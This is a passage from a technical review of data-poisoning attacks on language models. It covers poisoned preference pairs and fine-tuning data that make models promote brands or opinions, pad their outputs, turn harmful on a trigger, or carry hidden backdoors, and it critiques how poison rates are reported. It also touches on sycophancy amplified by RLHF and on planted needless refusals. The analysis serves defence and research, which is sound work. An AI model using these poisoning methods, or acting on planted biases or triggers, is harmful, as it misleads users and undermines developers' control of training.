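The extra reasoning sometimes improved accuracy. With one "TODO", QwQ-32B answered 78% of those mathematics problems correctly, compared with 49% for the clean model. On easier school problems, the reasoning more than doubled in length but accuracy stayed about the same, which is closer to what the attacker wants.

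It makes sense that these attacks use examples, since developers mostly train reasoning on checkable rewards, without preference labels.

Li and colleagues' attack, from October 2026, is the closest to ordinary use. They fine-tuned small open models to summarise documents, and poisoned 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary by pairing the request with a long one. When the prompt contained the phrase "Tell me seriously", summaries of legal cases were six to seven times longer than normal, and summaries of news articles were about twice as long. The summaries were still accurate, so a user's main complaint would be the higher bill.

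In another version, the trigger was the word "Briefly". The clean models had learned to write short summaries when the prompt contained "Tersely", while the poisoned models wrote long summaries when it contained "Briefly" or one of several synonyms. People often use such words, so this comes close to a planted preference that works on ordinary prompts. Clean models also wrote more for the synonyms than for "Tersely", but the poisoned models wrote much more.

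These increases are far larger than RankPoison's 36%, but the attacks have the advantage of fine-tuning examples that show the model the long text it should write. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the growth roughly followed the length of the examples. A poisoned reward can only raise the score of longer answers that the policy generates itself.

The difference in size also affects what kind of attack this is. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, class attacks that raise a model's running costs as attacks on availability, and argue that the harm depends on how much spare capacity a service has and whether it caps the length of outputs. A chatbot that reasons for 17 times as long could overload its servers or hit such a cap. One whose refusals are a third longer would keep running, and its owner might attribute the higher bill to a model that tends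 to give long answers.

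## What the reported poison rates measure

Baumgärtner and colleagues give the size of their attack as 1–5% of the original dataset. That range covers four percentages, each with its own numerator or denominator:

| Dataset | What the attacker added | Size before the attack | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 3,500 preference pairs | 348,718 pairs | 1.0% |
| SHP | 2,000 fine-tuning examples | 38,984 examples | 5.1% |
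| HH-RLHF | 2,000 preference pairs | 43,835 pairs | 4.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 43,835 examples | 2.3% |

SHP has about nine pairs for every question, and the researchers fine-tuned on only the highest-voted answer to each. The planted answers therefore made up a much larger share of the fine-tuning examples than the injected pairs did of the preference pairs. HH-RLHF has one pair per prompt, so both rates are divided by the same total, and the fine-tuning rate is lower only because the contrast pairs added no fine-tuning examples. The poison rate for HH-RLHF was more than four times the rate for SHP when measured in preference pairs, but less than half the rate for SHP when measured in fine-tuning examples.

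### Percentages of different things

Papers that name the same dataset may calculate their poison rates from different totals. Researchers who poison "HH-RLHF" may mean the base helpfulness portion (43,835 pairs), the base harmlessness portion (42,537) or a training set of 160,800 pairs that covers both. A rate of 1% is about 440 pairs in the first, 425 in the second and 1,600 in the third.

Sanderson and colleagues give their fine-tuning poison rate as a share of 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, so their 2% is 90 examples. They fine-tuned on these 4,500 together with 20,000 ordinary instructions, which makes the poison less than 0.4% of the fine-tuning data. Their choice of base is defensible because the ordinary instructions have little to do with refusing, but a reader who takes the 2% as a share of the whole set will overestimate the number of poisoned examples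 more than fivefold.

The choice also affects one of their comparisons. They report that an attacker with a fixed budget does better to split it between fine-tuning and DPO than to use it all on DPO. The split attack poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs, while the other poisoned 1.5% of the preference pairs. These budgets are equal only if one adds percentages of different totals. In absolute terms, the split attack used roughly 450 poisoned examples and the other roughly 640. The result is therefore stronger than reported, because the split attack reached a high success rate sooner with fewer poisoned examples.

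### The lowest rates reported for DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, looked for the smallest share of flipped labels that makes DPO produce a harmful model. They used the 42,537 harmlessness pairs and three models of about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Their main figure is 0.5%, or about 212 pairs.

That figure assumes a capable attacker, who adds a trigger to the poisoned prompts and selects which pairs to poison. The attacker first trains a clean model with DPO, then flips the pairs in which training most raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. RankPoison avoids such pairs to protect the model's safety training, but this attacker wants to damage that training, so these pairs are the most useful. They differ between models: Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs,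 and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

The 0.5% figure also depends on how long training lasts. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 models' answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, flipping the selected 0.5% produced an average rating of 3.42, about the same as flipping 4% at random (3.43). After two passes, the selected pairs produced a rating of 2.09, compared with 1.99 for a random 0.5%. The paper sets no fixed rating above which a model counts as poisoned, so the minimum poison rate is partly a matter of judgement.

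Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, or some 10,600 pairs, when choosing them carefully, and about 50% when choosing at random. The rates are probably this high because the whole dataset is about harmlessness, so nearly every clean pair works against the attack. A trigger avoids this conflict because no clean prompt contains it. Promoting a rare name avoids most of it too, which is how Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded at 1% without a trigger. So neither the 0.5% nor the 25% is a good guide to how much data it takes to promote a brand.

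For PPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that put the minimum poison rate at 4%. Sanderson and colleagues found that flipping 5% of the reward model's labels achieved almost nothing by itself, but the attack succeeded when they also poisoned as little as 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22. So a poison rate for one stage of training can look harmless only because the other stages were clean.

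### The main attacks side by side

The table covers attacks on preference data and users' votes. Where a study gives only a percentage, the count is the percentage multiplied by the size of the dataset.

| Study | Rate | Count | Share of | Change to the data | What the attacker knows | Trigger | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | 1.0% | 3,500 | Preference pairs | Injected pairs | The dataset | No | Reward model's preferences; names in answers |
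| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 4.6% | 2,000 | Preference pairs | Injected pairs | The dataset | No | Reward model's preferences; names in answers |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | 4,800 | Preference pairs | Names added to winning answers | The dataset | Yes | Names in answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | 0.5% | 212 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset and a clean copy of the model | Yes | Harmfulness of answers |
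| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | 4–5% | 1,700–2,100 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset | Yes | Harmfulness of answers |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs | 25% | 10,600 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset and a clean copy of the model | No | Harmfulness of answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO only | 2% | 850 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset | Yes | Share of harmful answers |
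| Wang and colleagues | 5% | 16,500 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset and a clean reward model | No | Length of answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% | 90 | Preference pairs | Flipped labels | The dataset | No | Rank of one answer |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% | 200 | Feedback examples | Votes | Only the chatbot | No | Choice of a false statement |

Sorting the table by rate gives quite a different order from sorting it by count. For example, the voting attack by Hillel and colleagues has the second-highest rate but the second-lowest count.

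How successful an attack appears can depend as much on the measure used as on the poison rate. In the experiment on attitudes to AI in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, training raised the share of poisoned pairs that the model ranked as the attacker wanted from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model, but the effect on new prompts was limited. *SAFER* tests flip rates from 0.5% to 5%, but it scores only the reward model's judgement of safety and chat, so it does not show what a policy would learn from that model.

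### One poison rate and 22 models

In PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs for each of the 22 models. Their success score is the share of 8,552 triggered test prompts for which the model's answer contained the name, minus the share for a clean model. The table gives the average over Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration, in percentage points.

| Model family | Rise in mentions, from smallest to largest model |
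|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8 (0.5b), 29 (1.5b), 16 (3b), 31 (7b), 78 (14b), 54 (32b) |
| Qwen-1.5 | 37 (4b), 82 (14b) |
| Llama-2 | 67 (7b), 12 (13b) |
| OLMo | 10 (1b), 15 (7b) |
| Gemma-2 | 11 (2b), 9 (9b) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 (6b), 0.7 (9b) |
| Others | 4 (Phi-2), 18 (Llama-3.1-8b), 23 (StableLM-2-1.6b), 33 (Mistral), 43 (Llama-3-8b), 52 (Qwen-2-7b) |

The median is 21 points, and only five of the models went above 50. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The larger Llama-2 model was far more resistant than the smaller one, but the two largest Qwen-2.5 models were the most vulnerable in their family. Yi-1.5-9b's mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 points even after up to five passes through the data instead of one.

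The rise also depended on the name. Averaged over all 22 models, it was 16 points for Tesla, 31 for Trump, 34 for Starbucks and 35 for immigration. Fu and colleagues suggest that the differences may be related to how often clean models mention each name, but that doesn't explain the gap between Tesla and Starbucks. Clean models very rarely named either brand. In 8,552 answers, they named Starbucks at most three times and Tesla between two and ten times, yet the rise was about twice as large for Starbucks.

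At the same 3% poison rate, the trigger and the stage of training both made a large difference. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b, the rise was 2 points when the trigger was a row of dots and almost 100 when it was "energy saving mode". When Fu and colleagues planted the names in the fine-tuning data instead of the preference data, the average rise was 86 points instead of 4 in Phi-2, and 95 instead of 43 in Llama-3-8b.

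One model, Llama-2-13b, learned something closer to an ordinary planted preference. After the Starbucks attack, its mentions of the brand rose by 25 points with the trigger and by 16 points without it.

### Testing the log-linear law

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate between 0.01% and 5% for three models and two of the names. They report that the results follow a law of the form

log f = a × r + b

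where f is how often the name appears in answers and r is the poison rate, written as a fraction. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. Under this law, each equal step in the poison rate multiplies the frequency by the same factor. Here the frequency would double with every 0.48 percentage points, or about 780 extra pairs.

The numbers make sense only with natural logarithms. At a poison rate of zero, the formula should give how often a clean model names Tesla. Natural logarithms give e^−7.41, or 0.06%, which matches the 5 of 8,552 answers in which clean Llama-3-8b named Tesla. Base-10 logarithms would give about 0.000004%.

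At 3%, the formula's predictions can be set against the results of the main experiment:

| Model | Name | Predicted at 3% | Measured at 3% | Predicted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Tesla | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Phi-2 | Trump | 1.9% | 1.7% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8b | Tesla | 4.5% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Llama-3-8b | Trump | 189% | 86% | 7,300% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | Tesla | 6.5% | 65% | 140% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | Trump | 71% | 83% | 2,700% |

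Four of the six predictions for 3% are reasonably close. The one for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14b is too low by a factor of ten, and the one for Trump in Llama-3-8b is impossible.

Different definitions can't account for this. The paper's success score subtracts the clean model's frequency and the formula doesn't, but clean models used these names in less than half a percent of answers, and the measured column already adds that frequency back. For Qwen-1.5-14b, the paper also gives the raw count, 5,546 answers with Tesla out of 8,552, which confirms the 65%.

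The curve may come from separate training runs, or the regression may leave out some of the higher poison rates. Leaving them out would help explain why the fit for Trump in Qwen-1.5-14b has an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, even though the formula puts Trump in 2,700% of answers at a 5% poison rate. A regression that included a real result at 5% could hardly fit so well. The plot of the results is also confusing, because both axes are logarithmic, and a straight line on such axes would mean a power law, not an exponential relationship.

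Even where the law fits, it doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour, because exponential growth starts slowly. By their formula, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs (about 160) would raise Llama-3-8b's mentions of Tesla from 0.06% to 0.07% of answers, and poisoning 1% would raise them to 0.25%.

### Share or absolute count?

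These experiments vary the poison within one dataset, so its share and count rise together, and we can't tell which matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two for pretraining by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

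The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in an AI agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across those runs, so they are a weaker test of dilution.

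The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies, and training settings affect it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. The order of the examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards almost erased their effect.

Success at the end of pretraining also doesn't guarantee success in a finished chatbot. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning after poisoned pretraining. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the backdoor still worked on about 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and below, it worked on at most 1.4%.

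The poison's share of the training data does seem to matter for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that models became worse at predicting clean text as the poison rate rose. The decline followed a power law in the rate, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. One would expect this when the poison has no particular target, because all the clean data then counteract it.

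None of these studies used preference pairs, but the smaller attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues allow a rough test. The last column shows how often the poisoned reward model preferred the target sentiment to the wrong one. Clean models did so about half the time.

| Dataset | Injected pairs | Poison rate | Target sentiment preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1,000 | 2.3% | 58% |
| SHP | 2,000 | 0.6% | 84% |
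| HH-RLHF | 2,000 | 4.6% | 92% |
| SHP | 3,500 | 1.0% | 92% |

The results never fall when listed by number of poisoned pairs, as they are here. Listed by poison rate, they are 84%, 92%, 58% and 92%, with no trend. The two attacks with 2,000 pairs also used the same mix of pairs, so they are fairly comparable. The poison rate on SHP was only an eighth of that on HH-RLHF, yet the reward model learned most of the preference. Four results from two very different datasets can't prove much, but they suggest that in attacks without a trigger, the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data.

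The two views are easier to reconcile if the poison is weakened only by clean examples that bear on the same choice, as in the Lumo example. In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues added harmless instructions but kept the number of clean refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so the clean data most likely to weaken the attack never outnumbered the poisoned data.

The same number of poisoned pairs can promote a real name less effectively as the clean dataset grows. In the 160,800 pairs that Fu and colleagues used, 56 winning and 53 losing answers mentioned Tesla. Suppose each of those answers is in a separate pair, and an attacker without a trigger makes the Tesla answer win in 4,800 more. By the formula for the best-fitting bonus, w is ln(4,856/53), or 4.5, and a Tesla answer has a 99% chance of beating an equally good one. If the clean dataset grew to 10 million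 pairs of the same kind, it would contain about 3,480 wins and 3,300 losses for Tesla. The same 4,800 poisoned pairs would then give a w of 0.9 and a 72% chance of winning. More clean data would not weaken an attack promoting an invented brand, because the data would still never mention it.

This affects how much a large dataset protects a developer against poisoning. If only the percentage of poisoned pairs mattered, an attacker who needed 1% would have to plant 10,000 pairs in a dataset of a million. But 2,000 might be enough if only the number mattered, and a dataset collected from more people and websites would offer more places to plant them. The second estimate is probably more accurate for a little-known name.

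### What a poison rate should come with

A percentage is useful to other researchers only if they can recover the count from it. For each stage of training, a paper should therefore give the number of corrupted examples and the size of the exact subset they went into. It should also state whether the attacker added examples, rewrote them or flipped their labels. For a name or another rare attribute, the number of clean pairs that differ in that attribute may be more informative than the size of the dataset.

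The result also depends on what the attacker could see, whether the prompts contained a trigger, and the training settings, including the number of passes over the data and the learning rate. Measuring success requires a clean baseline and tests on new prompts, with separate results for the reward model and the policy. A claim about a *minimum* rate also requires a stated threshold for success and results showing that lower rates failed to reach it.

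For an invented attack on behalf of Lumo, such a report could be quite short:

- **Data:** The attacker injected 1,000 pairs into 43,835 (2.3%), of which 40 had named Lumo in one answer only. No planted text entered fine-tuning.
- **Access:** The attacker could read the dataset but not the model, and used no trigger.
- **Training:** The reward model made one pass through the data, and the policy then trained with PPO.
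- **Result:** On matched answers to new prompts, the reward model's preference for Lumo rose from 50% to 96%. The share of the policy's answers that named Lumo rose from 0.1% to 4%. Both are averages over three runs, and 500 pairs had no measurable effect on the policy.

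## How much of the bias the trained model takes over

In the invented report on Lumo, the reward model nearly always scored answers higher when they named the brand, but the policy seldom named it. A gap this wide is quite possible, because training can only reward answers that the policy writes. If the policy hardly ever mentions Lumo, training has few such answers to reward.

Inheritance is how much more often a policy's outputs show the promoted attribute because the policy was trained on the poisoned reward. The best baseline is a copy of the policy trained in the same way on a clean reward, since ordinary training can also change how often the attribute appears. Many experiments instead compare the trained policy with the policy before training, which doesn't separate the two effects.

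### The limit under a drift penalty

If an answer that names Lumo scores w points more than an equally good one that doesn't, the optimum of the PPO objective multiplies the odds of naming it by e^(w/β). A starting rate of p then becomes

p × e^(w/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(w/β))

With w/β = 4, the odds grow by a factor of 55, which raises a rate of 0.1% to 5%, or a rate of 10% to 86%. The table shows other cases and the highest rate that best-of-32 can reach.

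| Starting rate | w/β = 1 | w/β = 2 | w/β = 4 | Best-of-32, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% | 28% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

Real answers with the attribute don't all get the same bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for the rise in the rate that allows for this:

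rise = p × (1 − p) × (m_with − m_without) / Z

Here m_with is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's answers with the attribute, m_without is the same average for its other answers, and Z is the average over all of them. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient, so its version looks slightly different.)

When rewards vary little compared with β, the rate rises by roughly p × (1 − p) times the gap in average reward, divided by β, where p is the starting rate. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. If the gap is a tenth of β, the rate rises by 2.5 percentage points from 50%, by 0.9 from 10% and by 0.01 from 0.1%.

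When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can decide how much of the bias the policy takes over. Suppose nine in ten answers that name Lumo are clumsy adverts scoring 2 points below the policy's other answers, and the tenth scores 5 points above them. On average, the Lumo answers score 1.3 points lower. With β = 10, the odds of naming Lumo fall by about 10%. With β = 1, they rise 15-fold, because the optimal policy strongly favours the high-scoring tenth. The average gap in score can therefore predict the wrong direction of change for a heavily optimised policy, and Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of the same kind.

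They also tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. For prompts in which a user states a false belief, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a policy more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others. The test doesn't show how well the formula predicts the size of the change.

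Actual training may stop far short of the optimum. With w = 3.9 and β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds by e^39, so a policy that named Lumo once in a billion answers would name it in almost all of them at the optimum. PPO would be very unlikely to reach this optimum, because it learns from answers it samples, and 100,000 samples from the original policy would almost certainly contain no mention of Lumo.

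Razin and colleagues also prove that training is slow if the reward hardly varies among the answers that the starting policy is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. A Lumo bonus of 3.9 adds about 0.015 to the variance if the policy names the brand in 0.1% of its answers, and about 1.4 if it does so in 10%. Other differences between answers also add variance, but the policy may learn from them long before it learns anything about Lumo.

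### The limit under best-of-N

A single round of best-of-N can raise the attribute rate to at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the share of the policy's answers that have the attribute. This is the chance that at least one of the N answers has it. In best-of-32, the limit is 95% if p is 9.2% and 65% if p is 3.2%.

The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so policies that start with the same average rate can end with different ones. A policy that names Lumo in 10% of its answers to every prompt could reach 97%. A policy that always names Lumo when asked about laundry, and never otherwise, would stay at 10% if a tenth of the prompts were about laundry.

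Reaching the limit also requires the reward model to put the attribute first every time. Shapira and colleagues show how selection changes the probability of any answer. If an answer scores at least as high as a share U of the policy's answers to that prompt, best-of-N makes it

N × U^(N−1)

times as likely, ignoring ties. With N = 32, the top answer becomes 32 times as likely and an answer at the 95th percentile 6.5 times as likely. An answer at the 85th percentile becomes only a fifth as likely as before. The break-even point is at about the 89th percentile.

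An attacker therefore needs a stronger preference than the pairwise figures might suggest. A Lumo answer that beats 85% of its rivals one at a time usually loses to at least one when there are 31 of them.

### Three rounds of best-of-32

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran the fullest test of inheritance, checking whether their 24 attacks on names carried over to the policy. The policy, FLAN-T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, first learned from the winning answers, including the planted ones, and then went through three rounds of best-of-32. An attack counted as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers to new prompts by the end.

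By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded: 11 of the 12 favourable ones and 7 of the 12 hostile. The table gives a selection. The first column of figures shows how often the reward model preferred the planted answer to the original winner, and the other columns show how often the policy named the target with the intended sentiment.

| Dataset | Target and sentiment | Reward model's preference | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
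|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, praise | 94% | 9.2% | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, praise | 95% | 3.1% | 20% | 79% | 99.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, criticism | 83% | 1.9% | 9% | 27% | 56% |
| HH-RLHF | Coca Cola, criticism | 71% | 0.8% | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| HH-RLHF | Pfizer, criticism | 77% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| SHP | Coca Cola, praise | 94% | 3.2% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
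| SHP | Pfizer, criticism | 91% | 9.7% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| SHP | Shell, criticism | 92% | 5.3% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

On HH-RLHF, all six favourable attacks ended above 99%. This would make the chatbot useless as a discreet advertiser, because it would praise a target such as Antifa even in answers to unrelated questions. The hostile attacks ended at 33% on average. On SHP, the averages were 71% for favourable attacks and 13% for hostile ones.

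The policies learned to mention the target more reliably than to express the intended opinion of it. After the attack with HH-RLHF that was meant to make answers hostile to Planned Parenthood, 99.8% of answers named the organisation but only 75% were hostile to it. Some of this gap may be measurement error, because PaLM 2's sentiment labels matched the researchers' labels only 80% of the time on this group of attacks.

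The paper is inconsistent about what these rates measure. A caption describes them as shares of top-ranked answers, but the text describes the rate after fine-tuning as how often the model samples the target. The caption seems more likely to be right. Planted answers made up 2.2% of the fine-tuning examples for HH-RLHF and 4.9% for SHP, but the rates after fine-tuning reached 14% and 31%, which is easier to explain if the poisoned reward model had already chosen the best of 32 answers.

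If the caption is right, the policy's own rate lags about a round behind the table, because each round trains the policy on answers selected from the previous round. Both readings give the same limit on growth from one column to the next, as long as fine-tuning reproduces the rate in its training data. Praise for Antifa could have risen from 9.2% to 95% in the first round but reached only 53%. Praise for Coca Cola on SHP could have risen from 3.2% to 65% but barely changed.

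The Coca Cola result is striking because praise for refugees on HH-RLHF started from almost the same rate, with almost the same preference in the reward model, and ended near 100%. One possible reason is that the reward model's preference was measured on PaLM 2's rewrites, while the policy wrote its own mentions of Coca Cola, which may have scored lower. These also had to score higher than the best of the policy's other answers, rather than a single Reddit comment. Or the policy may have mentioned Coca Cola mainly in answers to a few kinds of question, which would lower the highest rate it could reach.

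The effect of the hostile attacks that worked well on HH-RLHF grew quite steadily. For Antifa, Shell and Planned Parenthood, each round of training multiplied the odds of a hostile mention by 3.5 to 6.2. Several attacks on SHP, such as the one on Pfizer, stalled. Each round also raises the reward model's scores for the policy's other answers, so answers with a planted mention may have less of an advantage in later rounds.

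### Two thresholds that fit loosely

Baumgärtner and colleagues report that, with one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answers at least 82.8% of the time. They also found that every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model produced the wanted mention more than 5.3% of the time. They therefore conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean policy already mentions more often than that.

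Counting the 24 cases gives a less tidy result.

| Condition | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate after fine-tuning above 5.3% | 12 | 0 |
| Rate after fine-tuning of 5.3% or less | 6 | 6 |
| Reward model's preference of 82.8% or more | 17 | 3 |
| Reward model's preference below 82.8% | 1 | 3 |

Every attack that started from a rate above 5.3% succeeded, but so did half of those that started lower. Praise for refugees rose from 3.1% to 99.7%, and criticism of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF rose from 0.8% to 11%.

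These results also cannot show that a high starting rate is enough by itself, because no attack combined a high starting rate with a weak preference. In all 12 cases that started above 5.3%, the reward model preferred the planted answers at least 87.7% of the time.

The thresholds also depend on when the experiment stopped. Criticism of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF, the exception to the 82.8% rule, passed 10% only in the third round, when its rate was still growing by a factor of 2.7. The researchers suggest that longer training might let weaker reward models poison a policy.

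### The head start from poisoned fine-tuning

The attack partly caused the rates after fine-tuning, because it planted examples for the policy to imitate. This gave the reward model more mentions to select. A policy fine-tuned on clean data would presumably have started with lower rates, especially for rarer names.

To see what would happen if only the fine-tuning data were poisoned, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank answers from the poisoned policies. After fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean model picked few answers that named the target, even though the policy had written some. It picked many only when most of the answers named the target, which left it few others to choose from.

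The researchers suggest using different sources for the two kinds of training data, or at least a trusted source for the reward model's. Separate sources make the attacker's job harder, because planting text in one dataset would no longer supply both the mentions and the preference for them. The experiment only simulated this defence. The clean reward model ranked answers from policies already trained with the poisoned one, and the researchers did not then train a policy on the clean model's choices.

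The opposite experiment, with a poisoned reward model and clean fine-tuning data, would show more about how much bias the trained model inherits, but they don't report it. Sanderson and colleagues came closer to this test with their backdoor, which PPO produced only when both the fine-tuning data and the reward data were poisoned.

Their result doesn't extend to every attribute. The RankPoison experiments used ordinary instructions for fine-tuning, and the policy still wrote answers 36% longer than the clean policy's. The attack that rewarded exclamation marks multiplied their odds by about 186, from a rate well below 5.3%. Any policy already varies the length and punctuation of its answers, so training can select among them. An attacker promoting an invented brand would probably first have to get the name into the policy's answers some other way.

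### When the biased answers are also better

Honest labels can also raise a policy's attribute rate. Hahm and colleagues built an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-7B to write two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, whatever the subject. The other gave harmful advice and didn't mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers made preference pairs from the best and worst answers to each prompt.

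When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the preference pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, and in just 0.12% only the losing answer did. The pattern was similar with human annotators, at 36% and 1.3%.

If the answers had differed only in whether they mentioned "AI", the formula for the best-fitting bonus would give w = ln(41.21/0.12), or 5.8. The reward model scored the version with "AI" only 0.6 points higher on average when the answers were matched, so its scores evidently accounted for most of the difference through quality. The version with "AI" still scored higher 77% of the time.

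That was enough to raise the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO, and from 20% to 60% when best-of-16 selected the answers. The answers also got better, as expected when the same training rewards both quality and mentions of AI. Policies built to promote Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike also did so more often under best-of-N.

The increase in bias depended on the biased answers being better than the unbiased ones. Best-of-16 raised the rate of biased answers from 11% to 33% when they were only slightly better, but didn't raise it when the two kinds were about equally good.

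However, a biased reward does not explain the whole increase. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four public reward models, all of which preferred matched answers *without* the word "AI". The rate still rose, because this policy's answers without the word were much worse. A reward model with no preference for an attribute, or even a mild preference against it, can therefore make the attribute more common. Without a clean-reward baseline, researchers studying poisoning could mistake this effect for bias inherited from the reward model.

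### Giving a clean policy the biased reward

To separate the two effects, Hahm and colleagues trained two models that had no such link between bias and quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, trained reward models on the biased preference pairs, and ran PPO. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama, measured at the checkpoint with the best answers.

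These rises are modest compared with the jump to 100%, and they are measured against each model before PPO. Clean PPO might also have raised the rate, because a safer chatbot might say "as an AI" more often when it refuses a request. However, when a clean reward model selected answers from the two starting models, increasing N from 4 to 16 made mentions of AI slightly less common, which counts against this explanation.

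The rises are also far below the theoretical optimum. The researchers set β to 0.001, so a bonus of 0.6 points would make w/β equal to 600 and put "AI" in practically every answer. The odds rose only as much as the formula gives for a w/β of about 0.9 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama. The reward models for these two policies may have had a smaller bonus, but hardly small enough to explain the difference. More likely, PPO was far from its optimum at the chosen checkpoint.

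Hahm and colleagues also mixed biased pairs into ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. Under best-of-N, the bias began to grow at 5%, and it grew about as much as with the fully biased dataset. The paper doesn't say which policy wrote the answers in this test. This matters because if a policy's best answers already mentioned AI, the reward model would have to contribute much less to the bias.

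### A preference learned but seldom acted on

With DPO, the gap between preference and behaviour appears inside a single model. In the October 2026 experiment on attitudes to AI, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* started from two public models fine-tuned on clean data and ran one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF. In the poisoned 10% of the pairs, the winning answer was negative about AI, while the losing one gave similar information without the negativity.

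Both models learned the planted preference almost perfectly on the training pairs, but their responses to new prompts about AI changed much less. The share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The same paper's attacks on fine-tuning data, which planted other behaviours such as needless refusals, succeeded 82–100% of the time at poison rates of 2–10%.

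The paper suggests that the DPO loss may be responsible, since it depends only on how the two answers compare. Suppose the model gives the negative answer in a pair a probability of one in a trillion and the neutral answer one in 10 billion. DPO can reverse their order by making the neutral answer a thousand times less likely. The negative answer is then the more likely of the two, but the model is no more likely to write it than before. Fine-tuning on the negative answer would have raised its probability directly.

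The low starting rate probably matters as well. Going from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds by 42, and going from 1% to 7% multiplies them by 7.5. For models that started out negative about AI in 10% of their answers, the same factors would give final rates of about 82% and 45%. Each model was trained only once, so these factors are rough, and the difference between Pythia and Qwen could be partly chance.

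## The preferences reward models have without an attack

A reward model can favour a name, an opinion or longer answers even if nobody has tampered with its data. Clean reward models trained on SHP already preferred most of the answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues planted. Some of these biases are strong enough to change what a widely used chatbot writes.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

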